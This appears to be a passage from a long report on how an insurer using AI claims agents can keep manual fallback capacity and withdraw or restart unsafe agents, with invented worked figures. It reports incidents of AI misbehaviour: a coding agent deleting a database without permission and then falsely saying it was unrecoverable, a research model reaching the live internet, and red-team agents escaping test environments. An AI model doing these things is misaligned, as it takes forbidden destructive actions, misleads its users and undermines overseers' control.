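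These cases were harder than withdrawing an AI in some ways, since the hospitals lost their records and email, which an insurer could normally keep. They were easier in another way, because the surgeons, midwives and metalworkers had been doing the core of their jobs until the day of the attack, whereas a claims handler may not have judged a claim without an AI agent for two years. The cases are therefore better evidence about missing information, uneven recovery and exhaustion than about how well people make decisions that AI has been making for them.

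### CISA's guidance on manual skills

The 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners warns that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and may miss safety information that the AI misses. It recommends that operators train staff to check the AI against other evidence, such as a separate temperature sensor or their own senses, and to know what to do when its output is wrong.

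The guidance also asks for ways to return each AI-assisted process to manual work or traditional automation. Operators should set performance and safety thresholds for switching back to systems without AI, and include ways to bypass a failed AI in their emergency plans. An insurer could likewise decide in advance to stop its AI agents if, for example, a weekly check finds that more than 3% of their decisions are wrong.

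The guidance lists keeping people trained for emergencies as a benefit of human oversight, which is too optimistic for AI agents. Oversight may keep people trained if they make the decisions, but Bainbridge's argument and the research on pilots suggest that someone who mostly watches or approves gets much less practice. The guidance is also voluntary, and it doesn't set how long staff must be able to work manually or include a test of whether they can. A company could therefore follow it and still not know how well its fallback would work.

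### How a drill can mislead

A drill can make the fallback look much better than it is if staff know the date, because they will reread the manual, test their passwords and clear their queues beforehand. *No paper, but the same routines*, a study of two Norwegian hospitals, found that most interruptions to their electronic records were planned, so departments could prepare, and that the unplanned ones were short. None of the doctors had seen one harm a patient, but they found these interruptions hectic. This experience is weak evidence of how the hospitals would cope with an unexpected week-long failure. The insurer could tell staff that a drill will happen within the next three months but not on which day. Airlines similarly learn more from manoeuvres that pilots fly without a briefing.

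If the drill falls on a quiet day, the team may settle every urgent claim because there are only 30 of them. The insurer should therefore report how many claims each person settled per hour, and use that rate to estimate what would happen after a storm. The estimate will be too optimistic if storm claims are harder, so the insurer can add some closed files from a past storm to the drill to see how much longer they take.

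Managers may also staff the drill with their best people, often to protect customers. The result then applies only to weeks when those people are at work. Using the normal rota, with its holidays and sick leave, avoids this.

Short drills miss problems that build up slowly. Handlers can skip breaks for two days but not for four weeks. They can also put off work that doesn't look urgent. At Norsk Hydro, the delays in billing and reporting outlasted most of the lost production. *Cybersecurity of Hospitals* describes a German hospital that worked with pen, paper and fax machines after an attack in 2016. The hospital lost only a few hours of data, but it had a backlog of handwritten records to enter, and its spokesperson expected work to take a few months to return to normal. An insurer should run at least one drill across the end of a month, when its accounts and reports are due, and count the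 hours staff spend afterwards entering what they wrote down.

A drill can also make the fallback look worse than it is. Handlers may lose much of the first morning to a missing permission that takes five minutes to fix once found. Results usually improve in the second drill, partly because the insurer has fixed such faults and partly because the handlers have had practice. To separate the two effects, the insurer can record the hours lost to access problems and calculate its results with and without them.

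### Reading the results

The table shows invented results from a five-day drill at the insurer. The normal rota of nine handlers settled urgent claims while the agents handled the rest. An experienced colleague rechecked every decision. The insurer requires 300 claims a week, or 60 a day, with no more than 2% wrong, and expects the team to reach this within one working day.

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Week |
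|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claims settled | 22 | 41 | 52 | 61 | 64 | 240 |
| Wrong decisions | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 12 |
| Overtime hours, whole team | 0 | 4 | 9 | 14 | 18 | 45 |
| Claims that needed one senior handler's help | 9 | 14 | 15 | 16 | 18 | 72 |

The team did not reach 60 claims until Thursday, so restoration took four days instead of one. The insurer needs another way to cover the first three days, such as borrowing trained staff.

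On Monday and Tuesday the handlers got 7 of 63 claims wrong, or 11%, which is far above the 2% limit. From Wednesday to Friday they got 5 of 177 wrong, or 2.8%. A team with a true error rate of exactly 2% would do at least that badly more than a quarter of the time, so the insurer can't tell from this drill whether its handlers meet the standard once they have settled in. But it does know that someone should check every decision in the first two days.

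The team settled 64 claims on Friday, but it needed overtime to do so. Its nine handlers worked 81 hours instead of their normal 63 (seven each), settling about 0.79 claims an hour. At that rate, they would settle about 50 claims a day without overtime, or 250 a week, which is 25% of the insurer's total and short of the required 30%. Eleven handlers could meet the target in normal hours if the two extra people worked as fast as the others. The insurer can also use the measured rate in its capacity formula instead of guessing how much slower handlers have become.

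The last row shows that the team relied heavily on one person. Her colleagues needed her for 41% of claims on Monday and 28% on Friday, so they were probably learning but still depended on her. If she were ill in the week the insurer withdrew its AI agents, many urgent claims would wait or be handled incorrectly. The insurer should write down the answers she gave and run the next drill while she is on holiday.

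## Choosing how much capacity to keep and what it costs

If a drill shows that an insurer's fallback team is two handlers short, the insurer has to decide whether closing the gap is worth the money and how to do it. It can pay staff to practise, pay former staff to stay available, or give the AI agents less of the work.

### Ways to keep capacity

The most direct method is to settle a fixed share of claims without the agents. This keeps handlers in practice, and because they follow the manual procedures every week, someone will notice an expired login or an outdated instruction. Some professionals already do this on their own. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) describes a radiation oncologist who makes at least one treatment plan a week without the planning software and thinks staff need time set aside for manual practice.

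There is little evidence on what share of tasks people should keep doing without AI. Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, simulated people who had to do some of their tasks without AI. A 10% share preserved 37% more capability than the baseline, and a 20% share preserved 92% more. These are relative gains, so if people in the baseline kept a third of their skill, those with a 20% share would still keep less than two thirds. The model's forgetting rates come from a single observation in each of four fields, so an insurer shouldn't treat 20% as a tested figure.

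US nuclear regulators instead set a minimum number of hours. Gan and Gan (2026) report in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* that a licensed reactor operator must work at least seven 8-hour or five 12-hour shifts in the role each quarter, about a tenth of a full-time job. Operators who fall short must complete 40 hours under supervision before they resume, and all operators take an operating test every year. An insurer could copy all three requirements.

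Rotation spreads the same practice over more people but adds handovers. Turns have to be frequent enough that nobody goes more than six months without settling claims. The insurer also has to choose who takes part. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) presents a theoretical model in which a firm concerned only with its fallback would give most practice to its least skilled workers, who have the most to gain. If workers can easily change jobs, the firm may favour its most skilled ones, because practice helps to attract them. An insurer that leaves the choice to team managers could therefore end up with a few excellent handlers and many who can't work alone.

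A paid reserve consists of former handlers who receive a yearly fee for agreeing to come back when called. It is a cheap way to keep people available, but their skills fade and their knowledge of current policies goes out of date unless the insurer also pays them to practise.

A small group of experts preserves the knowledge needed to train others and test a substitute AI. If each expert can teach five people, five experts could train 25 recruits at a time, but on the first day they could settle only 5% of the claims that 100 handlers used to settle. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025) warn in *Human Resilience in the AI Era* that a team can look well coordinated and still be fragile if every difficult case goes to the same specialist. The insurer should have at least two experts for each kind of urgent claim.

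The insurer can also automate only part of the process. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* that partial automation is often the cheapest choice, because the last few points of accuracy cost far more than the first. However, they calibrated their model on computer vision, and they found that when many firms share one supplier's system, each automates most of the task. An insurer that rents its AI agents is in that position, so it can't count on costs alone to keep people involved.

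The skills handlers keep also depend on which work the insurer leaves to them. If they do one step of every claim, such as final approval, they get no practice at the other steps. If they handle one kind of claim from start to finish, such as burst pipes, they practise every step, but only for that kind of claim.

| Option | What it preserves | What it costs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed share by hand | Skill, current procedures and working logins | Labour on claims that agents could settle | Few people practise if the same ones always do it |
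| Rotation | The same, in more people | Handovers and time away from other duties | Skill fades between turns |
| Paid reserve | Numbers | Yearly fees and practice days | People may not come back |
| Expert group | Deep knowledge and the ability to teach | A few full-time salaries | Very little capacity on the first day |
| Partial automation | Skill in the work that people keep | Savings forgone on that work | No practice in the automated part |

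### The cost for a 100-person process

This example uses invented numbers to compare two options, settling 10% of claims by hand or keeping a paid reserve. Before the insurer deployed agents, 100 handlers settled all its claims, and claim volume has not changed since. The insurer has kept 20 of the handlers to check payments and deal with exceptions. Each costs $66,000 a year, or $300 per working day. A handler who no longer settles claims can do 72% of an original handler's work, as in the earlier capacity calculation (0.8 × 0.9). With the agents off, these 20 could settle 14% of claims.

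The insurer employs ten more handlers, at $660,000 a year, to settle 10% of claims by hand. All 30 handlers take turns, so each spends about a third of their time on manual claims. If that is enough practice to keep them at full output, they could settle 30% of claims by hand on the first day.

The insurer pays each of the 40 former handlers in its reserve $5,000 a year, plus $3,000 for ten days of practice, for a total of $320,000. Suppose 24 of them return when called and need a month to leave their current jobs and complete a refresher. They also work at 72%, which raises capacity to 32%.

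The insurer could also combine the two, with five extra handlers, 25 people taking turns and a reserve of 20, of whom 12 come back. The last column of the table assumes, as before, that the insurer hires 15 people a month and trains them for two months, and that each does 70% of an original handler's work.

| Option | Extra labour cost a year | Capacity on the first day | Capacity after a month | Time to reach 30% | Time to reach 60% |
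|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | $0 | 14% | 14% | 3.5 months | 6.4 months |
| 10% of claims by hand | $660,000 | 30% | 30% | Same day | 4.9 months |
| Reserve of 40 | $320,000 | 14% | 32% | 1 month | 4.7 months |
| 5% by hand and a reserve of 20 | $490,000 | 25% | 34% | 1 month | 4.5 months |

The reserve costs about half as much as the 10% share and does slightly better after a month. But only the 10% share meets the requirement to settle 30% of claims within one working day. The reserve is a reasonable choice for work that can wait a month, but not for emergencies.

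Cutting 80 jobs saves the insurer $5.28 million a year before it pays for the AI. Settling 10% of claims by hand gives up an eighth of that saving, and keeping the reserve gives up about 6%. The manual share actually costs slightly less than an eighth, because the insurer pays no agent fees on those claims. Using the reserve adds $132,000 a month in wages for its 24 people, so the reserve is cheaper than the manual share unless the insurer uses it for more than about two and a half months a year.

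The least certain number is how many of the 40 former handlers would return. If fewer than 22 do, the insurer falls short of 30% even after a month. Visier found that 5.3% of laid-off employees had gone back to their old employer, which is discouraging, but that doesn't measure how people on a retainer would respond. The insurer can learn more from its own practice days, because someone who keeps missing them probably won't come in an emergency.

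Gan and Gan show why an insurer shouldn't count future recruits as part of its capacity. Suppose an organisation needs a capability of 1, loses 10% of what it has each period, and gets no benefit from new training until four periods after the AI fails. If it starts with 1, it will have only 0.73 by the fourth period. To have enough throughout, it has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.37.

The insurer needs a much smaller margin, because its handlers would be practising every day once the agents were off. But if 15% of its people leave each year, it would need about 31% on the first day to have 30% three months later, when its first recruits finish training.

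### The Santander protocol

An organisation can also consider its fallback before it automates anything. *When Not to Automate* (Rodríguez Arias, Chouliaras and de la Chica, July 2026), by researchers at the AI lab of the Spanish bank Santander, describes a procedure for doing this. The procedure puts each role through five tests, called gates, and stops at the first one the role fails. Gates 2 to 5 use risk scores from 0 to 1.

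| Gate | What it measures | Result needed to pass | What happens if the role fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Net benefit of automating | At least 15% | Keep the human role |
| 2 | Loss of tacit knowledge | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 3 | Loss of resilience | Below 0.70 | Keep the human role |
| 4 | Exposure to regulation | Below 0.70 | AI does the work and a person supervises |
| 5 | Loss of trust among customers and staff | Below 0.70 | AI assists and a person decides |

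A role that passes all five gates must also have a weighted average below 0.60 across the four risk scores. If the average is 0.60 or higher, a person has to supervise the AI. This check is meant to catch roles that come close to the limit on several risks at once.

Gates 2 and 3 bear most directly on manual fallback. Their scores are:

Tacit knowledge = 0.4 × (1 − codifiability) + 0.3 × irreversibility + 0.3 × criticality

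Resilience = 0.35 × recovery + 0.35 × adversarial + 0.30 × correlation

Codifiability is how much of the role's judgement people can write down. Irreversibility is higher if the work takes years to learn or only a few people know it. Criticality is higher if mistakes are serious or many other tasks depend on the role. In the resilience score, recovery depends on whether a manual backup exists and how long the organisation can tolerate an interruption. The adversarial term covers detecting new kinds of threat and how often cases go to a person. Correlation counts the automated systems that depend on the role.

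Rodríguez Arias and colleagues applied the protocol to four roles. Typing in invoices scored 0.00 for tacit knowledge and 0.23 for resilience, so the company could automate it. Sorting urgent faults in live computer systems failed on resilience (0.82), and senior reviews of system designs failed on tacit knowledge (0.80). Coaching for managers failed the trust gate (0.83), so AI could assist the coach but not replace them.

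The resilience score gives little weight to manual fallback. The form's only question about it is whether a manual backup exists, and answering "yes" lowers the score by 0.10. In one of the researchers' examples, a loan-approval role with no manual fallback scores 0.61 and passes the resilience gate, although the British version of the role then fails on regulation. An insurer using the protocol should answer "yes" only if a recent drill supports it.

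The protocol also covers whole processes, because a series of sensible decisions about single steps can leave nobody able to do the work. It issues an "automation debt" warning if the automated steps account for 80% or more of the time the whole process normally takes. In a loan process with five equally long steps, automating all five triggers the warning. If regulation requires a person to supervise one of them, the automated share is still 80%, but the legal requirement cancels the warning.

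Cancelling it is hard to justify on the grounds of keeping a manual fallback. Someone who supervises one step may never have done the other four without the AI, or even that one. The calculation also counts steps rather than cases, so an insurer that settles 10% of its claims by hand would get the same warning as one that settles none.

For now the protocol is more useful as a list of questions than as a calculator. Staff at the lab agreed on its weights and thresholds in early 2026 using expert judgement, and they are not official Santander policy. The researchers have tested the protocol only on stylised roles. They have begun comparing its advice with the results of past automation decisions but have no findings yet, and they haven't measured whether two analysts would score the same role alike. They assume by default that the resilience risk falls by 0.02 a year as AI becomes more reliable.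 By Bainbridge's argument, the risk for manual fallback would rise instead, because people get less practice with a system that rarely fails.

### The case for letting capacity go

Keeping full fallback capacity would mean employing all 100 handlers, which would cancel the labour savings. There are also good reasons to keep far less capacity, or none.

People have often given up skills without regret. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that meta-analyses of calculator use found that people's skills improved. It describes the field evidence of deskilling by AI as the contested Polish colonoscopy study, the comparison with aviation, and some small or correlational findings. An insurer that pays for practice is therefore guarding against a loss that nobody has measured in claims work.

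The comparison with calculators holds when a tool is easy to replace and people can tell whether its answers are right. An accountant whose calculator breaks can use another and get the same answer. But an insurer that replaces an AI agent may get one with the same faults, and testing the replacement requires someone who can judge unclear claims. By this reasoning, the insurer can let its staff forget how to format letters or copy data between systems, while keeping their ability to decide whether a policy covers a burst pipe.

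Manual work may also be worse for customers. Allianz's AI agents cut the time for small pet claims from days to hours, and a customer whose claim falls into the manual 10% would wait longer so that a handler could practise. If the AI also makes fewer mistakes, that customer is more likely to be wrongly refused. This is a serious objection where the AI is measurably better and mistakes are hard to reverse, as in medical diagnosis.

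But it is an objection to practising on live cases. Gan and Gan note that simulations or independent diagnosis can replace routine work, if tests show that people learn from them. They cite medical education research in which simulation with deliberate practice taught specific skills better than traditional clinical training. A handler can decide a claim alone, compare her answer with the agent's, and send the customer the better-supported decision. This takes the same labour and delays the customer only slightly. However, handlers who know the agent will catch their mistakes may take less care, so practising on some live claims is probably still worthwhile.

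The third objection is that the insurer may never use the capacity. If it expects one long withdrawal of its agents every 20 years, each use will have cost $6.4 million with the reserve or $13.2 million with the manual share. Other protection may be cheaper. Gan and Gan say the human reserve can be small or even zero if the organisation can safely delay decisions, suspend the service or obtain independent expertise in time. An insurer could do this for refunds on cancelled policies, but not for emergency repairs unless it has a substitute AI that doesn't share the fault.

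The insurer also needs less capability if it is more cautious during a withdrawal. In Gan and Gan's model, people who have lost most of their checking skill catch 21.5% of errors if they wrongly flag 5% of sound work, and 50.6% if they wrongly flag 20%. Claims handlers could pass every doubtful claim to an expert, although more customers would wait.

### Why a firm may keep too little

Even where none of these objections holds, an insurer may keep too little capacity. The savings from cutting 80 jobs appear in the next quarter's accounts, but the accounts don't record the lost ability to work without the agents. *The Capability Transfer* (Catrinescu, 2026) models a firm in this position. The firm loses no output until 2032 and only 1.5% by 2035, but by then its capacity for work that AI doesn't cover has fallen by about 41%. The dates come from one author's assumptions, but the order of events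 explains why a manager who watches only output would see no reason to pay for practice.

A well-informed firm may also choose to keep little manual capacity. In Gan and Gan's simulation, an organisation decides how much practice to pay for while an automated system helps its staff find errors. Staff with the best system catch 99.3% of errors while it works, but only 21.5% when it fails. With the weakest system, they catch 86.8% while it works and 75.0% when it fails. Even though the organisation pays for all the harm its errors cause, human skill adds so little while the best system works that practice no longer seems worth its cost.

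Most firms don't bear all the harm their errors cause. If an insurer refuses a family's valid claim, the family may have to borrow money or live in a damaged house, and may never complain. In the same simulation, with a system of middling quality, an organisation that bears all the harm catches 50% of errors when the system fails, while one that bears 30% of the harm catches 23%.

At 14 claims per handler per day, the 100-person process handles about 308,000 claims a year, so the manual share costs about $2 per claim. An insurer could probably absorb that, but a firm with margins as thin as the Finnish accounting firm's might not. A rival that keeps no manual capacity avoids the expense and can hire the people the first firm kept in practice. Singh and colleagues show that this can lead firms to invest less in skill, as economists have long argued about general training, but that the opposite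 can also happen because some workers choose employers who let them build skills.

Firms could agree to keep more people, but *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) argues that no voluntary agreement to limit automation would hold without outside enforcement, because each firm gains by automating regardless of what the others do. Its model is about firms losing customers when laid-off workers stop spending, so it supports the point about fallback only by analogy.

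Training new staff raises a similar problem. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) models novices who learn by working beside experts. Nobody can verify how much tacit knowledge an expert has passed on, so a contract can't enforce it. In the model, automating entry-level work can raise output immediately but lower later growth. An insurer saves money when it stops training juniors, but the eventual shortage of experienced handlers affects the whole industry.

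### Whether the law should require it

These incentives are the main argument for regulation. Financial firms in the EU and UK already need exit plans, but none of the rules requires them to show that people can do the work. A common minimum standard for manual capacity would stop careful firms from losing business to careless ones. It would also protect customers without anyone having to estimate how often an AI will be withdrawn, whereas a firm weighing costs against benefits has to guess. Making firms pay for more of the harm would help, but in Gan and Gan's simulation even an organisation that bears all of it falls below a 50% detection standard when its automated system is very good. Meeting that detection standard would add about 15% to the organisation's costs, and nothing for organisations with weaker systems.

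There are several good arguments against a requirement. A rule covering every process would force firms to preserve skills they could safely abandon. If the rule counted hours, firms could meet it by having staff handle only easy claims, and inspectors might struggle to check the hours, as the FAA did with manual flying. Nobody has yet shown how much practice keeps an office worker competent, so a legal minimum of 10% would be a guess. A minimum would also be hardest on small firms, which can't spread the cost of a reserve over many claims.

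Liability insurance is a possible alternative. A professional firm can promise to compensate clients for mistakes, which costs less if its staff can catch the AI's errors. *Insuring the Fallback* (Bauer, 2026), a theoretical paper by a consultant, models the insurers that cover such promises. In the model, more cover doesn't help clients tell which firms have kept their skills unless the insurer also audits the firms, for example by checking training logs and staff rosters. Bauer also notes that some general liability policies began to exclude generative AI in January 2026. Firms with the weakest fallback may therefore be unable to buy such cover, or may not want a policy that comes with an audit.

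The tax on automation that *The AI Layoff Trap* recommends would be a poor way to maintain manual fallback, because it would make AI agents more expensive without giving anyone a reason to practise the manual work.

A legal requirement is easiest to justify where an interruption could seriously hurt people who can't go elsewhere and the firm can't safely suspend the service. For that work, a regulator could require firms to show in an unannounced drill that they can handle a stated volume within a stated time, using staff, a reserve or a system that doesn't share the AI's faults. Because the drill tests the result, the regulator wouldn't need to know how much practice is enough. It would still have to choose the volume and find inspectors who can tell whether a claim was settled correctly, and those inspectors would need practice too.

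## Withdrawing an AI system that has proved unsafe

At the end of a drill, the insurer switches its agents back on. If it withdraws them because they are unsafe, it also has to find out what they did before it stopped them.

If an insurer's AI agents have been misjudging claims, the decisions they made yesterday, and perhaps over the whole past year, are suspect. A server failure at the provider does not affect the soundness of claims already settled. Switching to another model usually gets an insurer through an outage, but a substitute for unsafe agents may misjudge the same claims. Unsafe agents also keep working while managers decide what to do. At 1,000 claims a week, each day the managers take to decide adds about 140 files that someone may have to recheck.

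Managers rarely have proof that an AI system is unsafe when they must decide whether to withdraw it. They may have a cluster of complaints, a worrying sample or a warning from the provider, and they have to decide how much risk to accept while they find out more.

### Who can order it, and on what evidence

A provider can withdraw a model from all its customers, and a government can force it to, as happened with Fable 5. If the fault lies in how the insurer uses the model, or the provider doesn't accept that there is a fault, the insurer has to decide for itself whether to withdraw the system.

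In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) proposed a plan for deployment corrections, their term for any steps that restrict or remove a model after its release. They wrote for the developers of the most capable models, but much of their advice also suits an organisation that uses one. They recommend that a company write down in advance who may order a correction and what would trigger it, then train its staff to follow the plan.

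Toyota's production line is one example of how to share the authority to stop a system, because any worker there can pull a cord to pause it. In one invented scenario, an AI model starts misbehaving at about 1 a.m., while the chief executive is asleep. The leader of the night security team investigates and then shuts the model down without asking anyone. An insurer could give a shift leader in its claims department the same power.

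Letting more people stop an AI system means more false alarms. How many an insurer can tolerate depends on its manual fallback. If claims handlers can take over the urgent claims within a day, a mistaken stop leads to some overtime. If they can't, a mistaken stop leaves displaced families without a hotel, so the directors will probably reserve the decision to stop the system for themselves. Losing the fallback can therefore delay a withdrawal before anyone has weighed the evidence.

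Restarting the AI should be harder than stopping it. O'Brien and colleagues point to the Covid-19 vaccine trials. A company or an independent safety board could pause a trial when a participant fell ill, before anyone knew whether the vaccine had caused the illness. Before AstraZeneca could continue one of its trials, regulators in five countries, among them the UK and Brazil, had to agree.

An operator can withdraw an AI system because an assumption behind its safety has proved false, even without evidence of harm. In September 2026 OpenAI paused work on its most capable models after a research model reached the live internet during training. The *safety case*, the argument for why the system was safe enough to run, had assumed that the model couldn't do this, according to IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. An insurer deploying AI agents could likewise list the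 assumptions it relies on, such as that the agents can't change a customer's bank details and that a person sees every large refusal, and stop the agents if one proves false. Checking such an assumption may take an hour, whereas measuring an error rate can take weeks.

### When withdrawal is worth its cost

Suppose a British insurer suspects that its agents are refusing valid claims. It estimates the chance that they will cause serious harm if they keep running (p), the size of that harm (H) and the cost of running without them (C). It should withdraw the agents if

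p × H > C

Equivalently, p must be greater than C ÷ H. If the harm would be £50 million and running without its agents would cost the insurer £1 million, it should withdraw them once the chance of harm exceeds 2%. If most of its handlers have left and running without the agents would cost £10 million, it should withdraw the same agents only once the chance exceeds 20%.

An insurer with a weak fallback will therefore wait for more evidence. Suppose both insurers initially put the chance of harm at 1%. A weekly check then raises an alarm that is ten times as likely if the agents are faulty as if they aren't. The chance rises to about 9%, which is enough for the insurer with the £1 million fallback to stop its agents that day. The insurer with the £10 million fallback carries on until a second, independent alarm of the same strength raises the chance to about 50%. By then it will have made at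 least another 1,000 decisions.

These thresholds are based on the total harm, but an insurer usually bears only part of it. An insurer that expects to bear 30% of a £50 million harm will use £15 million in its calculation.

| Cost of running without the AI | Withdraw above this chance, counting all the harm | Withdraw above this chance, counting only the firm's 30% |
|---|---|---|
| £1 million | 2% | 7% |
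| £10 million | 20% | 67% |
| £20 million | 40% | Never |
| £60 million | Never | Never |

At £20 million, the firm would keep the agents running even if it were certain that they would do £50 million of harm.

Effects on outsiders can also be a reason to keep the AI. Customers wait longer when people do the work, and an insurer may leave this delay out of its calculations too. A regulator deciding whether to order a withdrawal should consider how both keeping the AI and withdrawing it would affect outsiders.

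Withdrawing an AI system can lead to mistakes by people who are out of practice. In the example of a five-day drill, handlers got 11% of claims wrong in the first two days. If a fault has raised the AI agents' error rate from 2% to 5%, handing their work to the handlers would at first lead to more wrong decisions. Withdrawing the agents might still be right if their errors all fall on the same group of customers, or if an expert has time to check the handlers' decisions but not the agents'.

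The formula also treats a 2% chance of losing £50 million as no worse than a certain loss of £1 million. A company that would go bankrupt if it lost £50 million should act sooner than the formula suggests.

Nobody will know these numbers precisely on the day, but the insurer can estimate C in advance from its drills and set its thresholds before customers are queuing. O'Brien and colleagues recommend low thresholds for mild corrections and high ones for a shutdown. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024), which builds on their paper, adds that thresholds are useful only if the company continuously logs and monitors what the model does.

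### Stopping or restricting

O'Brien and colleagues sort corrections into five kinds. The last column of the table gives an equivalent for a claims department.

| Correction | What a provider can do | What an insurer can do |
|---|---|---|
| Restrict users | Block some customers, or serve only approved ones | Send claims from a garage that has learned to fool the agents to a person |
| Limit frequency | Cap the number of requests per hour | Cap daily decisions at the number that handlers can check |
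| Limit capabilities | Filter outputs, or stop the model acting on its own | Let the agents approve claims but not refuse them |
| Limit uses | Ban high-stakes uses | Keep the agents on pet insurance and take them off house fires |
| Shut down | Take the model off the market | Switch off every agent and cancel its permissions |

Restricting the agents is often the best choice for an insurer with a weak fallback. Suppose a fifth of the work accounts for 80% of the possible harm, and taking the agents off this fifth costs a fifth as much as a full stop. The insurer with the £10 million fallback should restrict the agents once the chance of harm exceeds 5%, instead of doing nothing until it reaches 20%. It should stop them completely only above 80%. For the insurer with the £1 million fallback, the thresholds are 0.5% for the restriction and 8% for a full stop.

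Restricting the system works only if the insurer knows where the danger is. When a fault first appears, the insurer often doesn't know, and a restriction may leave the faulty part running. In the night-time scenario, an automatic limit first restricts access to a list of essential users, but about 15% of the answers they receive are still wrong. The security leader then shuts the model down completely, partly because nobody knows the cause.

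The scenario also shows a problem with keeping a service running for the users who need it most. Doing so makes sense when the danger comes from other people misusing the model, but if the model itself is faulty, the users with the most to lose keep getting bad answers.

### Which work to take back first

An insurer that can't replace its AI agents everywhere at once should start where an hour of a handler's time prevents the most harm. Suppose it fears the agents now get an extra 10% of decisions wrong. If wrongly refusing a house-fire claim does £20,000 of harm and the claim takes two hours by hand, each hour prevents about £1,000 of harm. For a £3,000 burst-pipe claim that takes an hour, the figure is £300, and for a £100 spoiled-food claim that takes 15 minutes, it is £40. These numbers are invented, but the order probably wouldn't change much with real ones.

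The insurer can let the spoiled-food claims wait, or let the agents approve them and accept some overpayments. It also has to tell people about the change. O'Brien and colleagues advise providers to list their safety-critical customers before anything goes wrong, so that they can contact them first and help them switch to another system or to human operators. An insurer could similarly ring families waiting for emergency housing before it puts a notice on its website.

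### Rechecking what the AI has already done

Switching the agents off doesn't correct their earlier decisions. If the fault could be six months old, the insurer may need to recheck about 26,000 claims. At half an hour each, that would take 13,000 hours, or about 1,860 working days for one handler. The handlers who could do this have just taken over the urgent claims.

Once the insurer has copied the agents' logs, prompts and settings, it can look for when the fault began by rechecking 100 randomly chosen claims from each month. If the error rate rose from 2% to 10%, a sample from after the rise would contain at least six errors about 94% of the time, and a sample from before it would do so less than 2% of the time. Rechecking the samples from six months takes 300 hours.

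Suppose the errors began eight weeks ago and affect only refusals, which are a tenth of claims. The insurer then has 800 files to recheck instead of 26,000, and the work takes 400 hours. The insurer should recheck refusals first in any case, because wrongful refusals do more harm than overpayments.

Some actions are much easier to reverse than others. IT Brew's *How reversible is an agentic mistake?* describes software that takes regular snapshots of files and databases and can restore them after an agent makes an unwanted change. An executive at Rubrik, which sells such software, warns that bank transfers and anything done outside the company are harder to undo. Avinash Rajeev of the accounting firm PwC suggests leaving critical steps to ordinary scripts, which can save an "undo file" with the original state each time they run. An insurer has to set up these snapshots or undo files before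 an agent makes a mistake.

An AI agent's own account of the damage it has done isn't reliable evidence. In July 2025 a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's database without permission and then told him that nobody could restore it. Replit recovered the data from saved checkpoints, and its spokesperson said that the agent had made up the claim.

The agents' mistakes may also be in the insurer's own records. A substitute model trained on past decisions may learn the same mistakes, and closed claims that handlers use for practice or tests may have wrong answers. The insurer should therefore mark every record that an agent created or changed, and keep a separate set of claims that people decided without seeing the agents' answers.

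### What remains after a withdrawal

In *AI Debris*, Frimpong (2026) uses that term for the effects an AI system still has on an organisation after the organisation withdraws it. The table lists the six kinds he identifies, with invented examples from insurance.

| Kind of debris | What remains | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy | Distrust of the organisation | Customers assume that any refusal is a computer's mistake |
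| Accountability | Repairs that nobody is responsible for | The claims department and the supplier each expect the other to recheck old decisions |
| Capability | Lost skill and know-how | Handlers can't judge a burst-pipe claim alone |
| Data | Wrong entries in the records | A customer whom the agents wrongly flagged for fraud still has the flag |
| Procedural | Steps that assume the AI is there | A form still asks for the agents' risk score |
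| Equity | Harm that nobody has put right | Families who never appealed are still out of pocket |

Frimpong illustrates the idea with two cases, neither of which involved AI agents. From 2013 to 2019 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning algorithm to flag childcare benefit claims as possible fraud, and it treated dual nationality as a sign of risk. A parliamentary inquiry concluded that the authority had wrongly accused about 26,000 families, many of whom had to repay tens of thousands of euros. In 2021, two years after the authority stopped using the system, government reports indicated that fewer than half of the recognised victims had received compensation. Repairing the harm can therefore take far longer than switching off the system, though the delay isn't evidence that officials had forgotten how to assess claims.

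The other case is Amazon's experimental hiring tool, developed between 2014 and 2017, which scored job applicants and learned to mark down CVs containing the word "women's". Amazon ended the project because it couldn't reliably remove the bias, though a reduced version stayed in limited use into 2018. Frimpong acknowledges that no independently verified account shows how the tool affected Amazon's later hiring, so any claim of a lasting effect is an inference. He treats this lack of evidence as a finding, since public reports describe why organisations withdraw an AI but hardly ever what happened inside them afterwards.

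He also proposes a procedure for withdrawing an AI system, in which the organisation formally authorises the withdrawal, preserves the records and reviews what went wrong. It then checks for each kind of debris, gives the people affected a way to challenge past decisions, and names someone responsible for the remaining risk. Finally, it corrects its procedures, retrains staff, explains the changes publicly and records the lessons.

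Frimpong acknowledges that the main obstacle is that the procedure asks an organisation to document its own failures. Those records could serve as evidence against it, while competitors that stay silent avoid the risk. He thinks organisations will adopt the procedure only if regulators or large customers demand it and the law gives some protection to those who report honestly, as in aviation.

The procedure also rightly includes a check of whether staff could still do the original task competently without the system, but the check comes too late to help with the withdrawal. An insurer that learns its staff have lost the skill only after switching off its agents can do little about it that week.

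### Bringing the AI back

A weak fallback also creates pressure to restart the AI too soon, because the queue grows every week. The insurer should therefore decide in advance what would justify a restart. O'Brien and colleagues recommend an extremely high bar for restarting models that could cause a catastrophe, with testing by both the company and outsiders. If the company can't fix the fault, it should retire the model. They also advise providers to exclude safety withdrawals from any promise to keep a service running, so that a contract doesn't push them to restart a dangerous model.

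In September 2026, OpenAI set itself two conditions for resuming model training. It had to confirm that it had closed the gap its model had used, and it had to do more *red-teaming*, in which testers try to break a system's defences. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI used teams of its own AI agents for the red-teaming, and that they found previously unknown vulnerabilities that let them escape their test environments. Checking only the original gap would have missed these. When OpenAI resumed training, it barred its most advanced models from the internet during the process, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. It also decided not to resume training the model involved in the incident.

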